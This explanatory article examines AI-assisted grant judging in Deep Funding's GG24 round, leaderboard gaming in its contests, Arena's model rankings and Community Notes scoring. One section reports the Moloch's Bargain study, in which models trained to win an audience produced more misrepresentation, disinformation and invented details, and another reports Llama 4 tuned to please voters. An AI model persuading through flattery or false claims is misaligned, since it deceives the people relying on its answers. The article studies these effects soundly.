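Niemerg built the Verdict judging app between October and December 2025 to address some of these problems. Judges first choose the three of 98 projects that they consider most valuable. The app adds seven at random, which they can swap for other random ones. They then compare projects in pairs and score the originality of three more. For each project, they see an AI-written summary of what it does and how widely people use it. For each pair, they also see which project an AI would choose, by what ratio, and why. They can skip any pair they don't feel qualified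 to judge.

When comparing dependencies in the trial, maintainers had to weigh essential libraries against formatting packages and other irrelevant tools. For Verdict, an AI agent searched each project's code and removed software that the project didn't directly use. A language model then compared the remaining dependencies in pairs, and had to make the best case for each one before choosing. Maintainers now see a table of the resulting weights and change the ones they disagree with. Niemerg says they might correct 4 to 7 entries instead of scanning 70 dependencies.

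Judges found this much easier. They praised the summaries more than any other feature, and several judged pairs that they might otherwise have skipped. Maintainers said that the AI nearly always identified the three to five most important dependencies. They also had knowledge that the AI lacked. For example, one argued that a dependency deserved far more weight because of its role in upcoming changes to the Ethereum protocol.

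Asking judges for their top three projects worked less well, because some felt they had to know all 98 before choosing. Niemerg also tried asking for the least valuable project, but judges found this uncomfortable and difficult, so the question was dropped.

### When the AI suggests the answer

A judge who starts from an AI's answer may simply repeat it. Niemerg meant the recommendations as a reference point that judges could accept or reject, but they came mostly from one set of project weights, published by Gasquez, who also competed in the contest. Niemerg used these weights to generate an answer for each pair, and told the model that writes the recommendations to disagree with that answer less than 10% of the time.

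The summaries used the same weights. The model had each project's rank when it described the project, along with examples of how the language should vary with rank. So even a judge who ignores the recommendation reads descriptions written to fit the ranking behind it.

Niemerg included the ranks because the summaries read like advertising without them. When Niemerg tried simulating real judges with AI, the simulations tended to choose whichever project came first and to give round ratios such as 5. Niemerg also invited other contestants to supply models, but had received none when *Lessons from Building Verdict* came out. The judges therefore see one competitor's opinions in another form, so Deep Funding's judging is no longer fully blind.

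Following an AI's suggested rating can make judges look more reliable while making the panel's average less accurate. Suppose judges' ratings scatter by 2 points around the right answer, the AI's suggestion is 1.5 points too low, and each judge moves halfway towards it. The scatter falls to 1 point, so the judges agree more. A single judge also becomes more accurate, with a typical error of 1.25 points instead of 2. But the typical error of the average of 20 judges rises from 0.45 to 0.78, because averaging reduces the judges' separate errors and leaves the one they all took from the AI.

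The problem is worse for dependencies, because the AI weights that fill in the maintainers' table also set the market's opening prices. If maintainers leave a mistaken weight unchanged, a trader who corrects it loses money, and the opening price looks accurate. Contestants in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* treated the AI's weights as their best guide to the judges' answers.

The published judgments show some independence from the AI's weights, differing by enough to move about a sixth of the money for the three projects they cover. One project's top three dependencies each got exactly 0.20, which looks like a person's decision. But nobody knows what the maintainers would have entered if they had started with an empty table.

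*Lessons from Building Verdict* reports no test of this effect, but one would be fairly easy to run. When the AI recommends a ratio of 4, the app could show half of the judges 16 and the other half 1, chosen at random. The change contains no information about the projects, so any resulting difference in the answers is due to the suggestion alone. The strength of the effect would be:

difference in the average log answer / difference in the log suggestion

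This measure is 0 if judges ignore the suggestion and 1 if they adopt it completely. If the two groups' typical answers were 8 and 2, it would be 0.5. Even if answers varied as much as they did in the trial, about 35 in each group would be enough to detect an effect of that size 80% of the time. These answers shouldn't affect any grants, and the organisers should tell the judges about the changes afterwards.

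Another group could judge without any AI help. To see whether the help improves accuracy, the organisers could compare this group's answers, and those of judges who saw the real recommendations, with the verdict of a large blind panel. For dependencies, they could swap two weights in the table and see whether maintainers notice.

In the meantime, Verdict could record the judge's own answer before showing the recommendation, then record any revision. The first answer could settle the bets, and the revision would show how much the AI influenced the judge. Any influence from the summaries would have to be handled separately, since judges read them before answering.

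### Finding people to judge

Verdict opened to the public in December 2025, and Buterin and the Ethereum Foundation shared the announcement. After about three months, it had roughly 50 logins, and only about 20 people had completed the process.

In their update, the organisers counted about 500 evaluations from 50 evaluators, including 200 comparisons of main projects, 50 originality scores and 240 judgments about dependencies. Each judge is supposed to make ten comparisons and give three originality scores, so most of the evidence about the main projects probably comes from about 20 people. Each of the 98 projects appears in only about four comparisons on average. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Gasquez called the judges' signal "even sparsier and weaker" than in the trial.

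Better software wasn't enough to bring in judges. Niemerg thinks the main problem was motivation, though logging in was also slow or failed for some people. Most of the data came from people Mehta had contacted personally. Nearly all the judgments about dependencies came from sessions in which Mehta went through the app with a maintainer, in person or on a call. Niemerg considers this the best data, though such sessions don't scale, and an organiser's presence could also influence the answers.

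GG24's judges receive only recognition, but paying them might not cost much. At the median pace, all 611 comparisons in the early trial data would take about 23 hours, which would cost $2,300 at $100 an hour. That is less than a tenth of the $25,000 GG24 set aside for its prize contest. The real cost would be higher, because some judgments take much longer than the median and somebody still has to recruit the experts. Payment could also attract people who click through quickly, although a committee already decides which judgments count.

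In notes on Deep Funding, Gasquez suggests rewarding maintainers for their comparisons and giving judges a public reputation. One possible measure of reputation is how close a judge's scores come to the final result, but Gasquez warns that this favours average opinions. A judge with unusual values would learn to hide them, so the panel would appear to agree more than it does.

Niemerg proposes requiring at least one person from each of the 98 projects to complete the judging process before the project can receive money. This would produce about 980 comparisons, nearly five times as many as GG24 had collected. Niemerg argues that it is fair for projects to contribute to a system that pays them, and that maintainers know their own work best.

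However, it would give every judge a financial interest in the result. If the judges' comparisons determined the grants directly, using squared log error, a maintainer who overstated their own project's value tenfold in one of 980 comparisons would raise its weight by about 12%. That is worth about $430 on an average grant of roughly $3,600. Originality would be even easier to inflate, because every extra 0.1 lets the project keep another tenth of its grant.

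The organisers could stop maintainers from judging their own projects. That would remove most of the incentive to judge unfairly, because when a maintainer compares two rival projects, marking one down mainly benefits the other. It would also lose some of the maintainers' knowledge. They could still help divide money among their project's dependencies, where their knowledge matters most and their answers don't affect the project's own share. However, some maintainers will have written some of those dependencies too.

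## What happened when real money was allocated this way

Gitcoin, which runs regular grant rounds for open-source software, held an early trial of competing models in spring 2025. It asked competitors to predict how its next round, GG23, would divide $1.5 million among projects. They had 36 hours, from when the list of projects became final late on 31 March until donations opened at noon on 2 April. Eleven sent in valid entries. According to *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, the best entry had a root mean squared error of 0.016 and the worst 0.034. The chief technology officer of Pond, the site that hosted the contest, estimated that guessing would give about 0.04. Gasquez won the $5,000 first prize, and Omniacs.DAO and Limonada won $3,000 and $2,000.

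This contest scored the forecasts for every project against the actual results of the funding round, without using judges or a sample. The forecasts didn't affect anyone's grant. The result shows that models can predict a funding round better than guessing. The winning models relied partly on donations in past rounds, so a harder test would compare them with a simple rule, such as predicting that each project will get the same share as last time.

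The organisers suggest using such forecasts to estimate grants for projects that missed a round, and to flag projects that received suspiciously more than predicted. In reply to a reader, they added that a popular but ineffective project might receive a lot of funding in the round but a low prediction from the winning model. That seems unlikely for these models because the prizes were for predicting the round's results, and a model with data on a project's popularity would be more accurate if it used that data to predict a high figure.

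### The 45-repository trial

In late 2025, Deep Funding's expert judges compared 45 software repositories, and their comparisons settled both a market and a prize contest with 30 entries. The organisers write in *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* that they used the winning model to divide funds among the projects through Drips, a payment tool. They don't say how much, and in the same update they call GG24 the first time the method distributes money.

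The contest's hidden judgments were probably harder to match than the published ones. The closest possible fit to the published comparisons missed by a factor of nearly 8. An entrant called Ash reports a score of 6.46 on the hidden set. If that score is also an average squared log error, Ash's predictions typically missed by a factor of about 13.

Competitors staked over $10,000 in the market, and the organisers got back all but about $6,000 of their liquidity. Of the ten competitors they subsidised, five made a profit and three a minor loss. These trading results, which the organisers call good news, are weak evidence that competitors can predict judgments they haven't seen. The market settled on the same judgments the contest used, and the organisers had published many of them as training data. If all 628 rows now available counted towards the settlement, a trader who fitted weights to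 the 407 published ones had already seen about two thirds of the data that settled the market.

### $350,000 for 98 projects

The organisers of GG24 used the trial's winning model to choose projects as well as to set the market's opening prices. They had collected 201 new repositories through an open call and from experts, and the model chose 80 of them. The organisers then removed any without recent changes and any labelled as apps in their own descriptions, which left 53. Adding 44 projects from the trial and Deep Funding's own repository brought the total to 98.

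The contest had not tested the model on choosing projects. The model had won by weighting 45 projects already on the organisers' list, but it was now rejecting 121 that it had never been scored on. The design recommends having judges check a sample of such decisions, but the organisers' account doesn't mention a check of these rejections.

At the time of the update, the market gave its largest shares to Foundry, a toolkit for developers, and to go-ethereum. Their shares of 3.3% and 3.1% would bring them about $11,600 and $10,900, before they passed anything on to their dependencies. An equal split would give every project about $3,600.

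Ash submitted the market's prices to the GG24 prize contest to test how well they matched the judges' weights. They scored 0.3879, according to Ash's write-up, *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*. The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights, so half of it, about 19%, is the share of the money that would have to move to match the judges. That would be about $68,000 if the whole $350,000 went to the projects that the public score covered. Ash's own models got down to 0.25 before the judges' weights became public, but only after more than 160 versions and a lot of feedback from the leaderboard.

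The round was due to end after Gitcoin's next round, GG25, and the organisers would then publish the judgments, pay the traders and set the grants. By early December 2026, they had apparently not announced a settlement, a final ranking on the hidden judgments or any prize payments. An entrant who stood third in the main contest when it closed on 19 June 2026 wrote that they were still waiting for the final ranking. All the GG24 scores below therefore come from the public leaderboards or from entrants' own tests.

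### A public score based on three projects

In one part of the GG24 contest, competitors had to divide the credit for each of 83 projects among the software it depends on, which took 3,677 weights in all. The public leaderboard scored only three of those projects, checkpointz, Prysm and Hardhat, which account for 162 of the weights, or 4.4%.

For each of the three, the scorer added up the absolute differences between a submission's weights and the judges' weights, then averaged the totals. As in the main contest, half the score is the share of the money that a submission would send to different places than the judges would.

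The original deadline was 19 May 2026. Shortly before it, the organisers extended the contest and published the judges' weights for all three projects. Releasing a public test set late in a contest does no harm if fresh judgments decide the prizes, but from then on the leaderboard mostly measured how closely competitors had copied the answers:

| Submission | Answers public? | Score | Money placed differently from the judges |
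|---|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted weights, unchanged | No | 0.346 | 17% |
| Omniacs.DAO, search guided by scores | No | 0.343 | 17% |
| Ash, adjustments guided by scores | No | 0.27 | 14% |
| James, formula based on the AI draft | No | 0.164 | 8% |
| Ash, model built from source code and AI ratings | Yes | 0.360 | 18% |
| Ash, prompts written after studying the errors | Yes | 0.075 | 4% |
| Trees trained on the published answers | Yes | 0.0175 | 1% |
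| Anas, published answers copied | Yes | about 0.0000000002 | 0% |

Anas's write-up in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* reports a total error of 1.037 over the three projects for the AI draft, which maintainers edited in the Verdict app.

Ash spent more than two months on this contest. Ash made over 50 early submissions, each a small adjustment in response to earlier scores, but they stopped improving at about 0.27. After the answers were released, Ash built a new model from scratch. It counted how many source files import each dependency, combined the counts with ratings from more than 500 calls to language models, and scored 0.36, slightly worse than leaving the AI draft unchanged.

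Ash then researched each large error and wrote the explanations into prompts for another language model. In the prompt for Prysm, Ash wrote that three libraries deserved "each ~0.20" and a fourth about 0.0002, which are the judges' own figures. The score fell to 0.0753.

Ash writes that the language model reached its allocations independently, from the reasoning in the prompt, but the prompt also contained the numbers. When Ash gave the task to a model from Perplexity, it assigned the three libraries 0.154 each, and Ash marked it down for hedging below the specified values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned 0.20 for each, and Ash used it for Prysm. Choosing a model this way favors one that repeats the judges' answers, which doesn't help much with the 80 projects that have no known answers.

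Ash acknowledges this limit. Two of the final submissions treat those 80 projects differently but have the same score, because the leaderboard ignores those projects. Ash trusts the 0.36 model most for new projects. When Ash set its parameters using two of the three projects and tested it on the third, the total error was 1.13, compared with 1.09 when Ash used all three. That is somewhat reassuring, but Ash had also chosen and corrected the model's features after seeing its mistakes on all three projects, so none of them was really new to the model.

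### A model that learned to correct the AI draft

Another entrant trained gradient-boosted trees, a standard machine-learning method, to predict how far the judges' weights would differ from the AI draft. A dependency's rank in the draft accounted for 60% of the model's feature importance, and other figures from the draft for another 17%. The entrant acknowledges that the model is essentially a "rank-calibrator" for the draft, and that a baseline made without the draft might look quite different.

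The model scored 0.0175 on the leaderboard, after training on the same 162 answers that the leaderboard used. The entrant also tested it properly, by training on two projects and predicting the third. The average error was then 0.0151 per dependency, which the entrant takes to be consistent with the leaderboard score. But the leaderboard adds up the errors over a whole project. With 23, 69 and 70 dependencies in the three projects, the equivalent score is:

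(23 × 0.0269 + 69 × 0.0075 + 70 × 0.0109) / 3 ≈ 0.63

The uncorrected AI draft scores 0.346. If the reported errors are right, this model's corrections nearly double the draft's error on a project new to the model. A funder who chose by the leaderboard would have preferred the model to the draft.

James had the best score from before the release, 0.1637, and led the leaderboard for several days. James also started from the AI draft, then raised the weight of dependencies that many projects use, that are among the 98 funded projects, or that have many stars and downloads. This halved the draft's error and is the best evidence that competitors can improve on it, though the evidence comes from three projects and a leaderboard that allowed repeated attempts. James noted that everybody could get a perfect score after the release, and was "not sure how winners will still be judged".

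The final ranking could settle this if enough judgments are still hidden. If the organisers' 240 judgments about dependencies are the same kind of item as the 162 published weights, and judges have added none since, only 78 are still hidden. Prysm alone has 70 dependencies, so the hidden test might cover only one or two more projects.

### Nothing for the projects nobody judged

On 3 June 2026, the organisers of the main contest, which divides the money among the 98 projects, published the judges' weights for 50 of them. An entrant called Achankun had worked for three months to lower a score from 0.4297 to 0.2555. Achankun then copied the 50 published weights, gave each of the other 48 projects a weight of about 0.00000000005, and went to the top of the leaderboard with a score of almost zero. If the organisers had used this submission to divide the $350,000, each of those 48 projects would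 have received less than a hundredth of a cent.

Achankun concluded that "the best model is the jury itself", which is true for the 50 projects whose weights the organisers had published. The submission contains no information about the other 48, which are the ones the design needs competitors for.

Omniacs.DAO had found a milder version of this before the release. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, the team says it asked ChatGPT and Grok for a strategy, and their answer was to treat the leaderboard as feedback, or in the team's words, to "leaderboard hack a bit". Setting the weights of roughly the last 29 projects to zero improved the score from 0.3626 to 0.3275. The team took this to mean that judges dislike spreading money over minor projects, but the leaderboard covered only some of the projects, so it can't show what the judges think of the rest.

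In the part about originality, the same team submitted all zeros, all ones and other simple patterns to work out the scoring formula. It then took the top score by giving every project 0.76, which is close to the judges' average. The organisers later published 16 of the 98 answers. An entrant called Casuwyt, writing in the same thread as *Field Notebook*, reports an error of 0.0107 on those 16, but also used them to calibrate the model. Casuwyt notes that the other 82 projects make up 84% of the test.

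Entrants who tried to predict the uncovered projects were much less certain. After the organisers released 171 of the judges' comparisons, Ash could closely fit the weights of 59 projects but had no comparisons for the other 39. Ash prepared three submissions that gave those 39 a combined share of 18.9%, 21.0% and 24.5%, or between $66,000 and $86,000 of the $350,000, depending on how much Ash trusted a language model, an older model and a manual review. Ash advises testing a prompt on projects with known answers first, because a prompt can sound right and still give a project 0.2% when the judges would give it several percent.

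These write-ups also contain some encouraging evidence that a careful competitor can predict these judges better than the market did, at least for projects like those the judges chose. One of Ash's models asked a language model directly for each project's percentage of the funding. When Ash left out each of the 50 published projects in turn and predicted it from the others, the estimated score was about 0.24, well below the 0.39 for the market's prices. However, Ash had seen all 50 answers while designing the model.

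### What would show that the money went to better places?

In notes on Deep Funding, Gasquez asks how the programme measures success and compares it with image recognition, where a system succeeds if it names the object in the picture. Grants have no correct answer to check against, and once the weights are final, nobody checks whether they were good. Gasquez asks for falsifiable hypotheses that would show whether Deep Funding is "better".

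The organisers' published measures of success for GG24 are counts of judges, evaluations, accepted evaluations, traders, subsidies, money staked and valid contest entries. All of these could rise while the grants got worse, so they don't show whether the money was allocated well.

The hidden judgments could provide a first test with almost no extra work. The organisers could predict that the market's final weights will match those judgments better than an equal split, the opening prices, or a direct fit to the published comparisons. If the opening prices matched better, trading would have made the allocation worse by the judges' standard. This would test how well the system predicts the judges, but not whether following them helps Ethereum.

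How much an old project should get depends on what the grants are for. A team from Bhutan raised this in the thread where Gasquez and other entrants in the 45-repository trial described their methods. If the grants are meant to reward past work, an old and very influential project should get a lot. But money meant to improve the software people will use next should go where more of it would make the most difference, so an ageing project with strong competitors should get less. Gitcoin's page for the GG24 round defines value as "past, present and future", which leaves the choice to each judge.

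The judges seem to have favored projects for their past and present importance. Ash found that projects with high weights tended to be mature, widely used and hard to replace, while signs that a project needed funding had either a negative or an unreliable relationship with its weight. These weights may be fair if the grants are meant as rewards, but they make it harder to argue that the grants keep underfunded software alive.

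The Bhutan team also noted that if the organisers use the winning model to divide the money, the grants depend on which judgments happened to be in the test set. A different test set could have produced a different winner. To measure this effect, the organisers could pick the winner many times from random subsets of the hidden judgments and publish how much each project's grant changes.

### Why not use the comparisons directly?

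Gasquez asked why the organisers don't skip the market and pay projects according to the comparisons. GG24 provides a partial answer. The released comparisons left out 39 of the 98 projects, so a direct fit could not score those projects. Competitors can help by estimating the missing scores, but more judging would also provide them. Six comparisons for each of the 39 would come to 234, or about 11 hours at the trial's pace. Even at $1,000 an hour, to allow for recruiting and checking the judges, this would cost less than half the prize contest's budget.

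Maintainers would have to review 80 more projects to cover the dependencies, but the organisers already have the AI draft for those and can use it without a contest. A contest is worth its cost only if the winning entry improves on the draft for projects that no maintainer has reviewed. James's score suggests this is possible, but the held-out test of the boosted trees shows that an entry can appear far better than the draft when it is actually far worse.

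The sums are also small. If projects keep 77% of their grants, which is about the judges' average for originality, around $80,000 of the $350,000 will go to dependencies. The organisers expect the money to reach about 3,000 repositories in all, so the average dependency would get less than $30. They say it is an open question how many will claim their money.

### Who would pay for it

Buterin and Gitcoin each committed $175,000 to the GG24 grants, according to *Gitcoin OSS Domain*, the proposal for the round. Running the round was to cost about $80,000 more, of which the Ethereum Foundation would pay $55,000 and Gitcoin $25,000. That is 23 cents for every dollar of grants, and about as much as all the dependencies together would receive. Buterin had earlier put up a $200,000 prize pool to start the experiment, according to *deepfunding jury analysis*. Most of the money has therefore come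 from the design's inventor and organisations close to it, which is normal for an experiment but is little evidence of demand from anyone else.

A reader of the GG23 results had seen no demand for simulated funding rounds, and objected that whether anyone would pay for one mattered more than whether the idea was interesting. The organisers agreed that this was the hard question. They said funding had dried up, so for the moment they could do little more than interview potential funders.

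They argue that costs should fall with repetition. Most GG24 entrants uploaded a list of weights, which is useless for a new set of projects. If competitors submitted working programs instead, a later round could run them again, and funders could pay a fee for a first draft of their grant allocations. Judges' comparisons would also remain useful as training data. Gitcoin's usual method, quadratic funding, adds matching money to small donations and favours projects with many donors, but it needs a new crowd of donors each time. Gitcoin's summary of GG24 lists about 1,286 donors in the quadratic rounds on one platform, and 50 judges for Deep Funding.

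The savings depend on good programs staying good as the projects and judges change, and the GG24 leaderboards can't show whether they will. The savings also depend on people continuing to enter the contests. The organisers say data scientists find them fun, but don't yet know whether anyone would take part without prize money.

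## Public rankings and AI-written notes, where judges see the answers

Deep Funding's competitors submit numbers, so its judges can work out their own answers and a formula can measure how close each competitor came. No simple formula can measure how close a chatbot's reply or a correction to a news post comes to what a judge would have written, since two excellent answers may not share a single sentence. Organisers therefore usually show the judges these answers and ask which is better.

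When judges see the answers, a competitor can win by persuading them as well as by being right. Suppose an AI system can check the facts in its reply for 2 cents. Most judges wouldn't notice the errors this removes, so checking raises its chance of winning a vote by only 1 percentage point. Confident wording and neat formatting cost nothing and raise that chance by 5 points. Every competitor will use both, but will check facts only if a win is worth at least $2. If judges noticed errors five times as often, checking would pay once a win was worth 40 cents.

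Two large public systems use open judging. Arena is a website that ranks AI models by its visitors' votes. Community Notes, on the social network X, uses volunteers' ratings to decide which corrections appear below posts. Both collect far more judgments than Deep Funding's few hundred.

### From votes to ratings

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, started in 2023 as an academic project. Its judges are visitors to the site, who each type a question, see replies from two unnamed AI models, and vote for the better reply or declare a tie. By June 2026 the site had 10 million monthly visitors and had collected 82 million votes, according to the research firm Sacra. Arena also ranks models separately for tasks such as programming and web search. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists GPT-6 Astra as added to the search ranking in October 2026.

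A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every AI model a rating R and predicts each vote from the difference between two ratings:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose B has a rating of 1,200, and A wins 60 of 100 votes against it. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so A's rating is 1,200 + 400 × log₁₀(1.5), about 1,270. If B beats C 60% of the time, C's rating is about 1,130. Even if no one has compared A and C directly, the model multiplies the odds to get 2.25 and predicts that A would win 69% of the time. The prediction can be wrong if, for example, A is best at programming, C is best at poetry, and the votes come from different mixtures of questions.

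Uncertainty in the votes makes the ratings uncertain. For two evenly matched models, the standard error is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, if the opponent's rating is known exactly and there are no ties. That is 35 points after 100 votes and 11 points after 1,000, the minimum number of votes Arena requires before it lists a model.

Small differences in rating can matter a lot to the companies being ranked. Arena became a company in April 2025 (The Next Web, 2026), and investors valued it at $1.7 billion in January 2026, according to a press release from LMArena (2026). Sacra says Arena's revenue grows with the number of evaluations its customers run, which depends on how actively AI labs test and release models. Arena therefore earns money from the same kind of companies it ranks.

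### The best of ten equal models

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its new Llama 4 model that it had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the version Meta had released to the public.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2 million votes on 243 models, reported that Meta had tested 27 unreleased variants on Arena in March alone. Google had tested ten between January and March, and the researchers found no unreleased variants from academic labs. A company could test many variants privately, release the one with the best score, and leave the other scores unpublished.

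This inflates the published score even if the variants are all equally good. Each measured rating is the true rating plus a random error, and a company that picks the highest rating is mostly picking the luckiest error. For ten equal variants with normally distributed errors, the best score is on average 1.54 standard errors too high:

| Equal variants tested | Excess in standard errors | Points, 1,000 votes each | Points, 3,000 votes each |
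|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena correctly replied that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. But a company that may publish whichever score is higher can gain four places from that noise.

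The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Arena estimates about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues' simulation figures are much larger but inconsistent. They give about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily.

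That spread matters because real variants aren't equally good. Suppose the true ratings of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 1,000 votes. The best one will score about 35 points above the average variant. About 27 of those points reflect a real difference in how much voters like it, and 8 are luck. As new votes come in after the release, its lead will shrink to about 27 points.

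Arena argues that fresh votes soon remove the bias and that helping companies find their best model is good. The 27 points are a benefit if voters prefer the chosen variant because its answers are better, but if they prefer it because it flatters them, private testing has helped the company find the most flattering variant. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first public response didn't address cherry-picking, and added that publishing the withheld scores would help the community see how well companies are building useful models.

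Arena changed some of its rules afterwards. Under the September 2025 policy of LMArena, as it was then called, a model tested before its release has a preliminary score until enough new votes come in. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 models had dropped out of the voting, although the official list of retired models contained only 47. But under both this policy and a later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies can still test several variants privately, and Arena shares the results only with them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a strict limit, such as three variants at a time, and to publish every score.

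### Who gets the questions

Each vote also gives the companies whose models competed a real question from a visitor, which can help them train their next model. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all this data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of the contests, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for Reka, a small startup.

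Arena says that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that it reweights the votes to keep the ratings unbiased. Reweighting can correct the ratings, but Reka still lacks the questions that its models weren't sent.

To see how useful Arena data is, Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that the model would gain as much with human voters. The objection is fair, but Singh and colleagues report that the test's rankings closely match Arena's.

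Another dispute was mostly about definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and said open models made up 40.9% of its data. The paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for models with downloadable weights gives 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

Most of the paper's authors work for Cohere, a company that competes on Arena, and they disclose in the paper that they began the study because they thought Arena was showing their model too rarely. Their stake in the rankings is a reason to check the figures, but Arena accepts in its reply that companies test many variants in private.

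### Correcting for style

Voters may prefer a reply because it is longer or has more headings, lists and bold text. Arena's correction for style adds these differences to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = difference in ratings + effect of the difference in style

The software estimates both parts from the votes. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5, but writes replies twice as long. If doubling the length multiplies the odds of winning by 1.3 across all models, A's corrected odds are 1.5/1.3, or about 1.15, and its lead falls from 70 points to 25.

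This correction reduces the benefit of padding replies, but it may also penalise a model whose replies are longer because they are more complete. It also adjusts only for features that the software measures, and flattery and false confidence are much harder to measure than the number of headings.

Surge AI, which sells human feedback to AI companies, argues that Arena's visitors often choose an impressive wrong answer over a correct one. In its example, Meta's customised Llama 4 answered "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis, but didn't give the time. Surge reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Random votes would produce about the same disagreement, so 52% seems too high to be typical of the whole site unless many of the 500 were ties or close calls. Surge also has a commercial interest in showing that paid raters do better than volunteers.

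Voters can also cheat. Arena hides the models' names, but studies of vote-rigging have found that an attacker can often recognise a model from its writing or its answers to well-chosen questions, and then vote for it every time. If a model has won half of 3,000 votes, another 100 wins raise its rating by about 11 points. If it appears in 2% of contests, the attacker needs about 5,000 contests to cast those votes, which is tedious by hand but easy to automate. Limiting votes per account and removing accounts that always favour the same company make this harder.

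### Training AI systems to win over an audience

Honest voting can also cause trouble if competitors learn to tell voters what they like to hear. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with about 8 billion parameters each, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians, and social media posts about news stories. The audience was another AI model playing 20 people, who each read two messages, commented on them and chose one.

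One training method had the model imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. The other also had it predict the audience's comments, and it usually produced larger gains. A third AI model then checked the messages for harmful content, such as claims that the source material didn't support. These are the results for the method that used comments:

| Task and model | Choices won against its untrained version | Harm | Before | After | Relative change |
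|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

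The relative changes can make small differences look large. For Llama's sales pitches, a 14% increase means about 27 misleading pitches for 1,024 products instead of 23. The increase for Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, is large in both relative and absolute terms. Populist rhetoric also rose for both models, as did encouragement of unsafe behaviour, which went from 0.98% to 1.37% for Llama and from 1.60% to 1.86% for Qwen.

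The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Training Llama by imitation alone raised its sales by 6.3% and misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

The results don't always show a trade-off between winning and honesty. Llama became more popular on social media and produced less disinformation under both training methods. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose from 0.91% to 1.43% under imitation alone, although it won almost no extra sales. So some of the harm may be a side effect of training that has little to do with competition. Training the models on randomly chosen messages would help separate the effect of training from the effect of competition.

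The audience also couldn't check the claims, because it saw the two messages but not the product description or news article behind them. The trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the description didn't mention, and that a bombing killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78. A made-up detail carries no penalty if no judge can spot it. A follow-up experiment could show the audience the source and test whether false claims still increase.

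El and Zou tested one of the gains on real people. Participants saw pairs of sales pitches from Llama, one from before the training and one from after, and chose the later one in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This shows that the simulated audience predicted well what people find persuasive in this task. It doesn't show that people preferred the pitches with false claims.

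### Notes that need agreement across a divide

Community Notes is designed to reduce the advantage of telling your own side what it wants to hear, a common kind of persuasion. Contributors propose short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everybody only if contributors who usually disagree find it helpful.

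Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the scoring under the system's original name. The software predicts the rating that a person u will give to a note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is. The software also infers a viewpoint for each rater, f_u, and each note, f_n, from the pattern of past ratings. It is given no information about politics, but the viewpoints correspond closely to left and right. The product of f_u and f_n is positive if the rater and note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score, the part of its appeal that neither generosity nor viewpoint explains.

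Suppose that 90 people with a viewpoint of +1 rate note P, and 81 of them find it helpful. Ten people with a viewpoint of −1 also rate it, and three of them do. Note Q gets 50 ratings from each side, and 40 people on each side find it helpful. If the baseline, μ + i_u, is 0.4 for everyone, the scores are:

| | Helpful ratings | Side +1 | Side −1 | Viewpoint f_n | Score i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
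| Note P | 84% | 90% | 30% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Note Q | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.4 |

An earlier rule showed notes if at least 84% of their ratings were helpful, so it would have accepted P and rejected Q. The new score is twice as high for Q. In effect, it estimates what a rater with no leaning would say, so a note can't pass just because one side turned up in large numbers. (The real software also pulls all these values towards zero, which lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.)

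The formula alone would score note Q the same as a note that 100% of one side and 60% of the other find helpful. X therefore has another filter that holds back notes whose early ratings are sharply split (R Street Institute, *AI Writers on Community Notes*).

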